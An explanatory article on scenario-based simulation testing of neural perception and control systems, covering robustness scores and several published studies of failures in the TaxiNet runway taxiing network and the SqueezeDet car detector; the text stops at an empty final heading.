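# Failures of neural perception and control found by scenario-based simulation testing

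## How a simulated scenario test finds a failure

Engineers use scenario-based simulation testing to find faults in machines that perceive and act on their surroundings, such as self-driving cars or aircraft that steer themselves along a runway. They describe a kind of situation the machine should handle, and a program generates many specific cases of it in a simulator. The machine's software runs in each case, and a second program checks whether the software met a stated requirement, called the specification. A test that violates the specification is called a counterexample, and the search for such tests is called falsification.

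The method suits software that contains neural networks, whose behavior comes from training on examples rather than from written rules. Nobody can tell from a large network's weights what it will do on a wet runway at dusk. Engineers can prove properties of small networks, but Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for such proofs. Testers therefore treat the system as a black box, choosing the inputs and recording what happens. A simulator also supplies situations that are rare or dangerous in real life. In *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) give the example of car accidents, which developers need in their data but can hardly collect on a road.

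### One test, in order

Boeing's experimental taxiing system, TaxiNet, is a convenient example because it is small. A neural network takes images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centerline and the angle between its heading and the centerline. A hand-written controller uses these two estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centerline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested the system as follows.

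They first wrote a scenario, a family of scenes from which a program can draw individual tests. It had six semantic parameters, or real-world properties: the aircraft's position across the runway, its position along the runway, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The aircraft could start up to 8 m left or right of the centerline, up to 2,000 m down the runway and up to 30° off the runway's direction, at any time between 6 am and 6 pm. Two thirds of the runs were dry, and the scenario allowed rain only under compatible cloud types.

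A sampler then picks one value for each parameter to produce a scene, such as 8:40 am, overcast, no rain, 3 m left of the centerline, 700 m down the runway, nose 5° to the right. Some samplers ignore the results of earlier tests, while others use them to choose which values to try next. Similarly, some fuzzing tools for driving software mutate earlier tests and keep the ones that came closest to a failure.

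The simulator, in this case X-Plane, renders a camera image of the scene. The network processes the image, the controller steers, and X-Plane calculates how the aircraft moves and renders a new image from the new position. Each test repeats this loop for 30 seconds. A monitor then compares the recorded path with the specification and stores a score with the six values that produced it.

Testers can write all this from scratch for each project, but the taxiing tests used two general tools, Scenic and VerifAI. Scenic, designed by Fremont and colleagues, is a language for writing scenarios. A Scenic program fixes how objects must relate to one another and leaves the rest to chance, because placing a dozen simulated cars purely at random would leave some facing sideways and others overlapping. A scenario can be as broad as "a car on the road" or as narrow as one car at given coordinates, with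 "a badly-parked car" somewhere between. VerifAI, which Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues introduced in *VERIFAI* (2019), runs the search. It sends sampled values to the simulator, monitors the specification, and collects counterexamples in a table with one column per parameter, where engineers can look for values that the failures share.

### The robustness value

A bare pass or fail gives a search very little to go on. After 500 passes, nothing indicates which of the 500 was nearly a failure. Monitors therefore compute a robustness value, written ρ, which measures by how much a run met its specification (positive) or broke it (negative). For the requirement "always within 1.5 m of the centerline", let d(t) be the aircraft's sideways distance from the centerline at time t, in meters, with left negative and right positive. Then

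$$\rho = \min_{t}\,\bigl(1.5 - |d(t)|\bigr)$$

The expression in brackets is the margin left at one instant, and the minimum picks out the worst instant of the run. Here are two invented runs, with six instants each for brevity (a real monitor uses every time step):

| Time (s) | Run A: distance (m) | Run A: margin (m) | Run B: distance (m) | Run B: margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
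| 6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| 18 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 | −0.8 |
| 24 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Run A has ρ = 0.4: it passed, with 40 cm to spare at its worst. Run B has ρ = −0.8, a counterexample that overshot the limit by 80 cm. The aircraft in run B recovered, and its average margin is a respectable 0.35 m, but the specification contains the word "always" and the minimum enforces it. (In the taxiing paper, Fremont and colleagues gloss ρ in passing as the greatest deviation beyond 1.5 m. Read literally, that reverses the sign; their formal convention is the one above.)

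Other requirements follow the same pattern, with "always" becoming a minimum over time and "eventually" becoming a maximum. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) also uses this standard definition. In the taxiing tests, an aircraft that starts 8 m off the centerline has broken the 1.5 m rule before it moves, so for those runs the testers required it to come within 1.5 m in the first 10 seconds and then stay there. For this requirement, ρ is the maximum, over all times t in the first 10 seconds, of the minimum margin from t onward. A later t can only raise that minimum or leave it unchanged, so ρ equals the minimum margin from 10 seconds onward.

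The score has a weakness when a specification mixes different quantities. Corso and colleagues give a collision-avoidance rule under which two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Horizontal gaps run to thousands of feet, so they can dominate the score, and a search guided by ρ may get little information about altitude. Rescaling the quantities helps if the tester knows their ranges in advance. The runway example does not have this problem because it uses a single distance in meters.

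### Single images and closed loops

The taxiing test is a closed-loop test, meaning the system's outputs move the vehicle and so change what its camera records next. In a component test, which is simpler, the tester feeds a network a fixed set of images and compares each output with the right answer, so the network's outputs don't affect the next image. A failure can be at the component level, such as a missed car in one image, or at the system level, such as a collision.

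In one of VerifAI's first demonstrations, Dreossi and colleagues had a simulated car approach a disabled vehicle behind traffic cones and varied, among other things, the disabled vehicle's color. The search found a scene in which that vehicle was orange and the network failed to detect the cones in front of it, so the car began its lane change too late and crashed. Their specification covered the whole car, requiring it to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not overshoot the lane change. They chose this approach because a formal specification for a perception network is very hard to write, since it would have to define in terms of pixels what counts as a cone.

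A network can steer accurately on single images and still fail a closed-loop test. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of test on three public networks that turn a dashboard-camera image into a steering angle, using 90 scenarios generated in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. A network passed the single-image test for a scenario if its average steering error was below 2.5°, and passed the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a meter of the lane center. The results differed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of scenarios for the three networks. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the network passed the single-image test but failed the closed-loop test. The two exceptions came from roads too short for the car to drift any further. In one run, the error stayed under 1° on every image, yet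 the car strayed more than 1.5 m from the lane center. Small errors add up in a closed loop because each one shifts the position from which the camera takes the next image.

Those percentages depend on the pass marks. An error of 2.5°, the limit, carries a car one meter sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. A steady smaller error will do the same on a longer drive, so the two tests were bound to disagree in some scenarios. The networks also drove badly, failing the closed-loop test in 72 to 76 of the 90 scenarios. Still, the correlation between the two raw scores, which doesn't depend on pass marks, was below 0.5 for all three networks. Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions, such as road shape or weather, under which the open-loop test would reliably predict the closed-loop result, and found none that held in more than about 71% of cases.

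Better component scores narrow the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results on NAVSIM, which scores a driving model's plans without letting them play out, with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.90, though only eight methods had complete data. Some rankings still changed, because models that stayed safe by making little progress did well on NAVSIM but lost points in the closed loop for driving slowly and running out of time. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes such mismatches to the structure of the tests, since an open-loop test scores a model in positions that an expert driver reached, while a closed-loop test uses the positions that the model's own driving led to.

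### Why a test failure rate is not a failure rate in use

Fremont and colleagues simulated over 4,000 randomly sampled taxiing runs, and the original TaxiNet met its specification in 55.2% of them. The scenario started aircraft up to 8 m off the centerline and turned by up to 30°, and it made 6 am as likely as noon. The testers chose these ranges for variety and did not claim that they matched how aircraft usually taxi, so the 45% failure rate in simulation can't be taken as the rate at an airport.

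The point is easier to see in symbols. Let x be a scene and p(x) the probability of meeting it. The failure probability is

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{x} p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[\rho(x) < 0]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. The system determines which scenes fail. The tester, by writing the scenario, determines p. A different p gives a different failure rate for the same software.

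A search that steers toward failures raises the measured failure rate further. In one experiment on a retrained TaxiNet, VerifAI adjusted its sampling toward failures for around 1,200 runs. By the end, the probability of starting between 1,400 and 1,600 m down the runway was about 79%, compared with 10% in the original scenario. As a simplified example, if every run starting on that stretch failed and every other run passed, the failure rate would be 10% with the original sampling and about 79% with the adjusted sampling. If aircraft in service started there once in a hundred runs, the rate in use would be 1%.

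Statisticians can undo the bias if they know both distributions. They multiply each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p is the distribution of scenes in real driving and q is the one the search used, and average over all runs. In the example, 79% of runs fail, and weighting each failure by 0.01/0.79 gives back the 1%. Corso and colleagues set out the conditions for this to work. The search must have some chance of drawing every scene that can cause a failure, and a badly chosen q produces a few very large weights that make the estimate unreliable. The method also needs a credible p, built from data or expert knowledge. This is usually the hardest condition to meet, because it requires estimating, for example, how often a car meets a stalled orange vehicle behind traffic cones.

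In *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) ran seven driving scenarios with several samplers, for 30 minutes each. The samplers that used earlier results found more counterexamples than the one that spread its tests evenly. The researchers calculated a confidence interval for the probability of unsafe behavior only for the even sampler, because the calculation assumes uniform random sampling. That interval applies only to the scenario as written and doesn't measure how often unsafe behavior would occur in real traffic.

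Software engineers drew this distinction long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, separate debug testing, which looks for defects to remove, from operational testing, which draws its tests from the pattern of actual use to judge how reliable the software is. Falsification is debug testing. Testers give up the reliability estimate because operational testing of a fairly safe system takes so many runs. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 random runs without a failure. Ul Haq and colleagues needed up to 20 or 30 minutes to simulate a single scenario on a desktop computer. At 20 minutes each, 30,000 runs would take one such computer over a year.

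The share of runs that fail in a fixed scenario can be used to compare two versions of a system. If both versions face the same distribution of scenes and one fails half as often, the difference is evidence about the software. The shares are not comparable when each version gets its own search for failures, because the two searches end up testing different scenes.

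## Runway taxiing networks: shadows, crossing runways and side markings

Several research groups have tested TaxiNet, the Boeing taxiing system described in the previous section, or closely related systems in the X-Plane flight simulator. They traced failures to particular things in the camera image, such as the aircraft's shadow or a line painted at the side of the runway.

Boeing built TaxiNet for Assured Autonomy, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA. Fremont and colleagues note that it is a simple prototype not intended for deployment. Its network has 24 layers, according to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025). The network estimates the cross-track error (the sideways distance from the runway centerline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centerline).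 The hand-written steering rule uses only those two numbers. If the network estimates that the aircraft is 2 m right of the centerline when it is actually on it, the rule steers left just as it would for a real 2 m error.

### What the failed runs had in common

Boeing gave the researchers at Berkeley a trained network without telling them which images it was trained on, so that they wouldn't know where the training data had gaps. After drawing their first conclusions, they learned the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated all the experiments. The results were qualitatively the same, so the failures weren't specific to one training run. All the published figures come from the repeated experiments.

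The runs used the six-parameter scenario described earlier, and the aircraft could have met its requirement from every start. It met the requirement in 55.2% of runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%. In roughly four out of five failures, the aircraft broke the 1.5 m rule but stayed on the runway.

VerifAI can group counterexamples automatically, but Fremont and colleagues had only six parameters, so they plotted the robustness value ρ of every run against each parameter instead.

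Time of day had a strong effect. Almost all late-morning runs passed, while early-morning runs consistently failed. The researchers attributed the early failures to dim light. The cloud data fit that explanation, since at 8 am the system did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky.

Performance varied little with starting position along the runway, except for starts between about 1,350 and 1,500 m. In that stretch, ρ fell to around −30, meaning that the aircraft ended up more than 30 m from the centerline. The airport map shows another runway crossing the test runway at about 1,450 m, and in the simulated images the centerline and edge markings both disappear at the crossing. Starts in that stretch make up 7.5% of the scenario, so the crossing could account for a large part of the 9.1% of runs that left the runway.

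The afternoon results were harder to explain. At 2 pm the effect of cloud reversed, and the system did worse under a clear sky than under stratus. Too much light couldn't be the reason, because the system did very well at noon, the brightest time of day.

### The aircraft's own shadow

The researchers compared images from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter, so the shadow would explain why the network performed poorly on clear afternoons.

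To test the idea, they wrote a new scenario with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, varying only the time of day. They ran it once as usual and once with shadow rendering switched off in X-Plane. In the usual run, ρ swung up and down strongly through the afternoon, and these swings disappeared when shadows were off.

Switching off the shadows gave the researchers stronger evidence than they had for the other two causes, which they identified by inspection, because it removed the shadows without changing the time of day. The map and images leave little doubt that the crossing runway caused failures, but they don't show whether the problem was the missing centerline, the missing edges or the sight of a second strip of runway. Some failures had more ordinary causes, such as starting at a steep angle or far from the centerline. None of the failures came from the steering rule, since the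 same runs all passed when the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the true values.

In *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, He, Yu and colleagues from NASA and Boeing found a similar afternoon problem in ACT, a system with the same parts as TaxiNet. Its network was trained on images from 9 am. The system's success rate was high from about 9 am to 1 pm, then dropped sharply when part of the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway. It was also lower before 9 am, when the images were darker. The researchers counted a run as failed only if the aircraft strayed more than 40 feet (about 12 m) from the centerline, so the afternoon errors must have been large. They inferred the shadow's role from its timing and did not test the system with the shadow removed. A likely reason it would matter is that the shadow had not yet reached the visible part of the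 runway at 9 am, so the network had no training examples of it.

He and colleagues also varied the simulated camera's brightness and contrast, running the aircraft from the same start each time. Bad settings sent it off the runway into the grass, usually on the left. One of the failures on their map was an aircraft that never moved because it had run out of fuel. They then put a small black square on the image to simulate dirt on the lens. It made little difference in most positions but caused large errors near the horizon or the front wheel.

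### Mapping every dangerous start

Random sampling can easily miss a failure that occurs only from an exact starting position. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) set out to map all the dangerous starting positions. They used a related network, which Katz and colleagues had trained on X-Plane images, and a simulated Cessna 208B Grand Caravan on a runway at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. They counted it as a failure if the aircraft strayed 10 m or more from the centerline, which takes it off the runway. Their results concern a different network from Boeing's and a much looser requirement than 1.5 m.

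The map they computed is a backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the system reaches an unsafe state within a given time. A state consists of three numbers, the cross-track error $p_x$, the distance along the runway $p_y$ and the heading error $\theta$. The aircraft taxis at a constant speed $v$ of 5 m/s, and the steering rule sets its rate of turn $u$ from the network's estimates $\hat p_x$ and $\hat\theta$:

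$$\dot p_x = v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot p_y = v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot\theta = u = \tan\bigl(-0.74\,\hat p_x - 0.44\,\hat\theta\bigr)$$

(The 2022 paper prints the sine and cosine the other way round, which would make an aircraft pointing straight down the runway slide sideways. The follow-up papers have them as above.)

Let $\ell(x) = 10 - |p_x|$ be the margin to the runway edge in state $x$. The calculation assigns each state a value $V$, the smallest margin on the path that starts there. This is the robustness value again, with 10 m in place of 1.5 m, but computed for every starting state at once. It begins at the end of the time window $T$, where no time remains and $V$ equals $\ell$, and works backward in small steps of length $\delta$:

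$$V(x,t) = \min\bigl\{\,\ell(x),\; V(x',\,t+\delta)\,\bigr\},\qquad V(x,T)=\ell(x)$$

Here $x'$ is the state the aircraft reaches one step after $x$. The worst margin from $x$ onward is the smaller of the margin at $x$ and the worst margin from $x'$ onward, which the recursion's previous step has already computed. States with $V \le 0$ form the tube. In continuous time the recursion becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation, which gives the method its name, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

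Finding $x'$ requires the steering command at $x$, which no formula gives because it depends on the camera image. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore laid a grid of 101 × 101 × 101 points over the states within 11 m of the centerline, between 100 and 250 m down the runway, and up to 28° off its direction. At each of the 1,030,301 points, X-Plane rendered the view, the network produced its estimates, and the steering rule turned them into a command. Each point needs only one image because the calculation stores the command and reuses it for every path. The result is approximate. Grid points are 22 cm apart across the runway and 1.5 m apart along it, and the aircraft's motion comes from the three equations above rather than from X-Plane's physics.

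From some starting positions and headings, the aircraft will leave the runway whatever the network does. For example, an aircraft half a meter from the edge and turned 28° outward crosses it in about a fifth of a second. The researchers therefore computed a second tube using perfect estimates and attributed only the difference between the two tubes to the network.

Much of that difference lay near the runway's edges. The network's errors were unusually large when the aircraft was close to an edge and pointing away from the centerline, with only a small part of the runway in view. The tube was also bigger for starts to the right of the centerline, although the tube for perfect estimates was symmetric. This is because the camera is on the right wing and has a wider view of the runway when the aircraft is on the left.

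### A side marking in place of the centerline

At 110 m down the runway, the morning tube was unusually large for starts on the right. Chakraborty and Bansal simulated a run from one of these starts and found that the images along the way showed a strip marking at the side of the runway. The network estimated the aircraft's position as if this marking were the centerline, so the aircraft steered toward the marking and left the runway.

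They checked the diagnosis by covering the marking with a runway-colored patch. The aircraft then taxied successfully from the same start.

The tube for 9 pm gave further evidence that the marking was the cause. Around the marking it was smaller than the morning tube, even though cameras usually do worse in the dark, and the start that had led off the runway in the morning was now safe. The marking was too dark in the night images to mislead the network. To confirm this, the researchers took the night image from that start and blended in the marking from the morning image in varying proportions, changing nothing else. The error in the estimated cross-track position grew as the marking got brighter. This agrees with the daytime test, in which removing the marking prevented the failure. The night test used single images, so it shows the error returning but not another departure from the runway.

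At 190 m, night was worse than morning for starts near the left edge. The night tube was larger there, and an aircraft that reached the centerline in the morning left the runway at night from the same start. The images show that the centerline at this position is clear in the morning but barely visible at night. Darkness hid the line the aircraft needed, whereas 80 m earlier it had hidden a misleading one. A test that varied the time of day but averaged over position would have mixed these two effects.

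### What the map cost

The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, most of it spent rendering images and running the network on them. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a full run from every grid point would have taken 67.5 days, at 6 seconds a run. (They put the number of points at about 100,000, but that many runs would take only a week. A total of 67.5 days implies nearly a million runs, which fits the size of the grid.)

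Few testers would search that way, so random sampling makes a fairer comparison. It took 145 simulations on average to hit the marking failure once. At 6 seconds each, that is about 15 minutes, so random sampling finds a single example faster. But that example is one runway departure among all the others, and someone still has to notice that it has a separate cause. On the map, the marking appeared as a bulge at a particular place.

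The grid is also slow to extend. Each tube holds for one time of day and one kind of weather, and adding another parameter at the same resolution would multiply the number of images by 101, raising the computing time from 6.5 hours to about 27 days. The VerifAI study covered six parameters with 4,000 runs, but it sampled each region of the scenario only sparsely.

### Tire marks and painted lines

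Fremont and colleagues also tested whether a tire mark on the runway would affect TaxiNet. They drew the mark with an X-Plane plugin, and their scenario originally had extra parameters for its position and appearance. The effect was negligible, so they removed the mark, leaving the six parameters of the published study.

The two findings are compatible. A side marking is a painted stripe like the centerline, while a tire mark is a dark smear, so a network trained to find the centerline is more likely to respond to a side marking. The networks and failure limits also differed. Finally, a hazard that appears once in 145 random runs changes the overall pass rate by less than one percentage point, so a mark could seem harmless in random testing and still send the aircraft off the runway from a few positions.

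### Other runways

The marking failure might have been specific to one runway at one airport. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) computed 12 tubes, one for each combination of three runways, two times of day (9 am and 9 pm) and two sky conditions (clear and overcast). They drew 20,000 random states for each tube and labeled the image from each state unsafe if the state lay inside the tube and safe otherwise. They used these 240,000 images to train a second network to recognize views from which the aircraft was heading for a failure, so that a backup controller could take over in time.

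This detector flagged several images containing runway markings, although nobody had labeled the markings. It also flagged daytime images from near the runway's edge but not similar night images, which can be safer because the lit runway lights help TaxiNet estimate its position. At San Francisco and Newark, which were not in its training data, the detector caught 90% to 96% of the unsafe images.

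This is weaker evidence about causes than the patch test, because a detector of this kind learns whatever tends to accompany failure, whether or not it causes the failure. But Gupta and colleagues found that images with markings were among those flagged across a wider set of runways and conditions than the first study covered.

The computation required by the grid limited how many conditions these studies could cover. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) replaced the grid with a neural network that learns the tube's shape jointly for three times of day and two kinds of sky. They also retrained the taxiing network on the failures they found.

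### Bright and dark images

Watson and colleagues studied the effect of light by sorting existing images, supplied by Boeing, into bright and dark and measuring the network's accuracy on each group. It classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The network divides heading into three bands about 23° wide and sideways position into five bands 3.2 m wide, so a wrong classification can be a serious error.

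In the dark set, the network's errors lean to one side. When the aircraft was near the centerline and pointing roughly straight ahead, the network classified 499 dark images correctly and put 621 in the class for aircraft near the centerline but turned more than about 12° to one side. The corresponding counts in the bright set were 964 and 44. When the aircraft was one band off to the side and pointing straight, the network classified 125 dark images correctly and put 765 in that same "turned" class. These errors push the steering the same way in image after image, whereas errors split evenly between the two sides would partly cancel out as the aircraft moved.

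Watson and colleagues built a simplified model of the whole system to see what such errors do in a closed loop. At each step, the model draws the network's output at random, using the frequencies counted in the image set, then applies the steering rule and moves the aircraft to its next band. A run fails if the aircraft gets more than 8 m from the centerline or turns more than 35° away from it. They calculated the probability of failure over two periods of 20 steps each, for three kinds of start. Each kind specifies where the aircraft begins with at least 90% probability, and the figures are for the worst case that meets this condition.

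| Light in the two periods | Start: near the centerline, pointing straight | Start: within 4.8 m, any heading | Start: far right, any heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Images from both sets mixed | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

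The bottom row shows the results for unsorted images, which an earlier analysis of the same system used. The mixed set gives 30.7% for a good start, which is ten times the figure for bright light and little more than half the figure for darkness. The order of the bright and dark periods can also matter. For starts within 4.8 m of the centerline, darkness first is much worse than darkness second, presumably because a bright first period gives the controller time to straighten the aircraft before dark.

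Watson and colleagues say the high failure probabilities should be treated with caution because the model is so coarse. The model also draws a new answer at every step, with odds that depend only on the light and the aircraft's current band. A real marking or shadow stays in view for seconds at a time and can mislead the network in the same way throughout. The model can't represent that, so its percentages are better suited to comparing bright with dark than to predicting how often an aircraft would leave the centerline.

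### Safety layers and proofs

Much recent work on the taxiing task assumes that the network will make mistakes and looks for ways to tolerate them. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) rebuilds the task with new simulated images and a different network to test a shield, software that restricts the controller to actions the shield can justify as safe. *GUARDIAN* (2026) demonstrates a filter that keeps the aircraft on the runway when an attacker disturbs the camera image.

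Other researchers want to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. A proof needs a mathematical description of what the camera will see, which neither X-Plane nor a real runway provides, so they train a second network to generate an image for each aircraft position and carry out the proof on the two networks joined together. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes such a pair among its test problems. The pair's four inputs are the cross-track error, the heading error and two numbers that represent everything else that can change in the image.

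The weak point of these proofs is the image generator. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, trained a new one with 50,000 parameters that reproduces unseen X-Plane runway images more closely than the older generator, which has 2.76 million. They state that a proof holds only for the system with the generated images, and that there is no formal link between those images and the camera's. In the standard version of the problem, the aircraft's state doesn't include its distance along the runway, so the generator has to treat differences between stretches as unexplained variation. Testing found failures at crossings and side markings, which exist only on particular stretches. If the generator never produces them, a proof that the aircraft stays on the runway doesn't cover them.

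## Object detectors: unusual poses, close cars and overlapping cars

TaxiNet outputs two numbers for every image, but a car detector's output varies in length because images contain different numbers of cars. The detector draws a box around each car it finds and gives each box a confidence score. It can miss a car, draw a box where there is no car, or put a box in the wrong place.

Testers summarize these errors using precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real cars that it finds. They usually judge whether a box is correct by its intersection over union with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common threshold is 0.5, which two boxes of equal size score when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. If several boxes land on the same car, only one counts as correct.

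### Rainy nights and overlapping cars

In the study that introduced Scenic, Fremont and colleagues tested SqueezeDet, a convolutional network that detects objects for self-driving cars, on scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Scenic set the cars' positions, headings, models and colors, along with the weather and time of day, and a plugin built each scene in the game. The researchers trained the network on 4,000 images of one to four cars, all facing within 10° of the road's direction. They tested it on 200 new images from the same scenarios, then on images with the time and weather fixed.

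| Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Any time and weather | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rain | 72.8% | 92.8% |

The detector found almost as many of the cars on rainy nights as at noon, but it drew about 37 false boxes for every 100 correct ones, compared with about 17 at noon. Fremont and colleagues suggest that the training set had too few rainy nights, since their default settings made rain less common than sunshine. The test changed the time and the weather together, so it can't separate the effect of darkness from that of rain.

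For a harder test, they wrote a scenario that places one car 4 to 10 m behind another and slightly to one side, so that the nearer car hides part of the farther one. This time they trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 images from "Driving in the Matrix", a dataset that other researchers had made by saving screenshots while the game's software drove around. Over eight training runs, precision averaged 72.9% (with a spread of 3.7 points) on ordinary images from that dataset and 62.8% (with a spread of 6.1 points) on the overlapping cars.

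Although precision was lower on the overlapping cars, recall was higher, at 65.7% compared with 37.1% on the ordinary images. Fremont and colleagues attribute the higher recall to the number of cars, since every overlap image has exactly two, while the ordinary images can have many and are harder in that respect. They interpret the lower precision as a sign that the detector placed its boxes badly.

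The counts behind the percentages fit that reading. For every 100 cars in the overlap images, the detector missed about 34 and drew 39 false boxes. For every 100 in the ordinary images, it missed 63 and drew 14 false boxes. A badly placed box counts as both a miss and a false box, so if bad placement were the main problem, the two counts would be close, as they are for the overlapping cars. The training data already contained many overlapping cars, but training on more of them still helped.

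### One car detected as three

Fremont and colleagues also investigated a single failure, in which SqueezeDet drew three boxes on an image of one car seen from behind at a slight angle. They wrote nine scenarios that kept most of the scene fixed and let a few properties vary, then generated 150 images from each.

The detector almost always found the car, with a recall of at least 98.6% in every variant, so precision shows how many extra boxes it drew. A precision of 50% means about two boxes per car, and 80% means about five boxes for every four cars.

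| What varied | Precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original image) | 33.3% |
| Car model and color | 80.3% |
| Position and viewing angle | 67.5% |
| Small changes to position, heading and color | 62.8% |
| Background, car model and color | 61.3% |
| Position, at the same viewing angle | 58.9% |
| Position and car model, staying close to the camera | 58.6% |
| Position, staying close to the camera | 53.1% |
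| Position, staying close and at the same viewing angle | 52.4% |
| Background | 50.5% |

As expected, the detector did better on every variant than on the original image, which the researchers had chosen because the detector failed on it. They learned more by comparing variants that differed in one respect. When the background varied, letting the car's model and color vary as well raised precision from 50.5% to 61.3%. When the car could be anywhere, letting the viewing angle vary raised precision from 58.9% to 67.5%. With the angle fixed, letting the car move away from the camera raised it from 52.4% to 58.9%. The researchers concluded that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed to the failure.

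The evidence for closeness is weaker than the evidence for the other two. It rests on a gain of 6.5 points, but the researchers describe the car model's effect among close cars, a gain of 5.5 points, as "small". They give no error margins, and differences of this size between sets of 150 images could partly be chance. Retraining on images of close cars did later reduce the number of false boxes, which supports the diagnosis.

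They also ranked the background as the least important factor, because varying it alone improved precision the least. But when the model and color already varied, changing the background lowered precision from 80.3% to 61.3%, the largest difference in the table between any two variants that differ in one respect. Other cars were evidently easy to detect in the original spot and harder elsewhere, so the effect of the background depended on the car. A method that varies one property at a time from a single starting image can easily miss this.

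### Rules learned from failures

Writing nine scenarios by hand for one image takes time. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019) used a program to look for the conditions that failures share. The study used SqueezeDet and the same game, with 10,000 training images and four new Scenic scenarios. Each scenario fixed the camera's location and varied other properties.

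They first labeled every test image correct or incorrect, using the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The detector's output for an image counted as correct if it scored above 0.8. If an image shows one car and the detector draws a good box and an extra one, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and the score is 0.67, which fails. In an image of four cars, the detector can miss one and still pass with 0.86, even if the missed car is the one pulling out in front. The failure rates of scenarios with different numbers of cars are therefore not comparable.

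One of the methods they tried, called anchors, started by fitting a random forest, a standard statistical model, to predict from a scene's properties whether the detector would fail. It then took one failed scene and looked for a short list of its properties that was enough for the forest to predict failure, almost regardless of everything else. Kim and colleagues added the resulting conditions to the Scenic program, generated 500 new images that satisfied them, and counted how many the detector got wrong. This check was necessary because the forest only approximates the detector. They also tried decision trees, which split the scenes on one property after another. These are the most effective failure rules they found:

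| Scenario | Conditions in the rule | Images wrong without the rule | Images wrong with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car sticks out from a traffic island | The car is within 8.84 m and is the game's PRANGER model | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car hides part of another at a junction | The first car is within 11.3 m, after 7:30 am, in any weather but "neutral" | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merge with the sun ahead | "Neutral" weather, before 8 am, with limits on one car's heading and another's color | 38.3% | 83.4% |
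| A car cuts in while another crosses the center line | Three particular car models, with limits on two cars' colors | 10.4% | 57.3% |

(The first rule also has a condition on the car's map coordinate, which mostly repeats the one on distance because the camera doesn't move.)

In the traffic-island scenario, the corresponding rule for success was that the car be more than about 11 m away, and applying it raised the share of correct images from 65.3% to 89.4%. Kim and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since one would expect a close car to be easier to detect. The result agrees with the debugging of the triple-boxed car, but the two studies used the same detector and game, so they are not independent evidence about detectors in general.

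The other rules need more caution. The researchers set the merging scenario in a place where the rising sun shines into the camera, so an early-morning rule suggests glare, but they didn't repeat the scenes with the sun somewhere else. In the cut-in scenario, if the program picks each car's model independently from the 14 available, fewer than one scene in 2,700 will have the three models in the rule. Such a rule describes a real group of failures but leaves most of the others unexplained. Kim and colleagues found that all their failure rules covered very few of the failures in the test images.

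The junction rule may have been weak because of pedestrians that Grand Theft Auto V kept adding near the camera. The Scenic program hadn't specified them, and SqueezeDet often misclassified them as cars. The game didn't let the researchers remove the pedestrians or record their positions. A rule can only include properties that the tester has recorded, so no rule could have identified the pedestrians as a cause.

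### Familiar objects in strange poses

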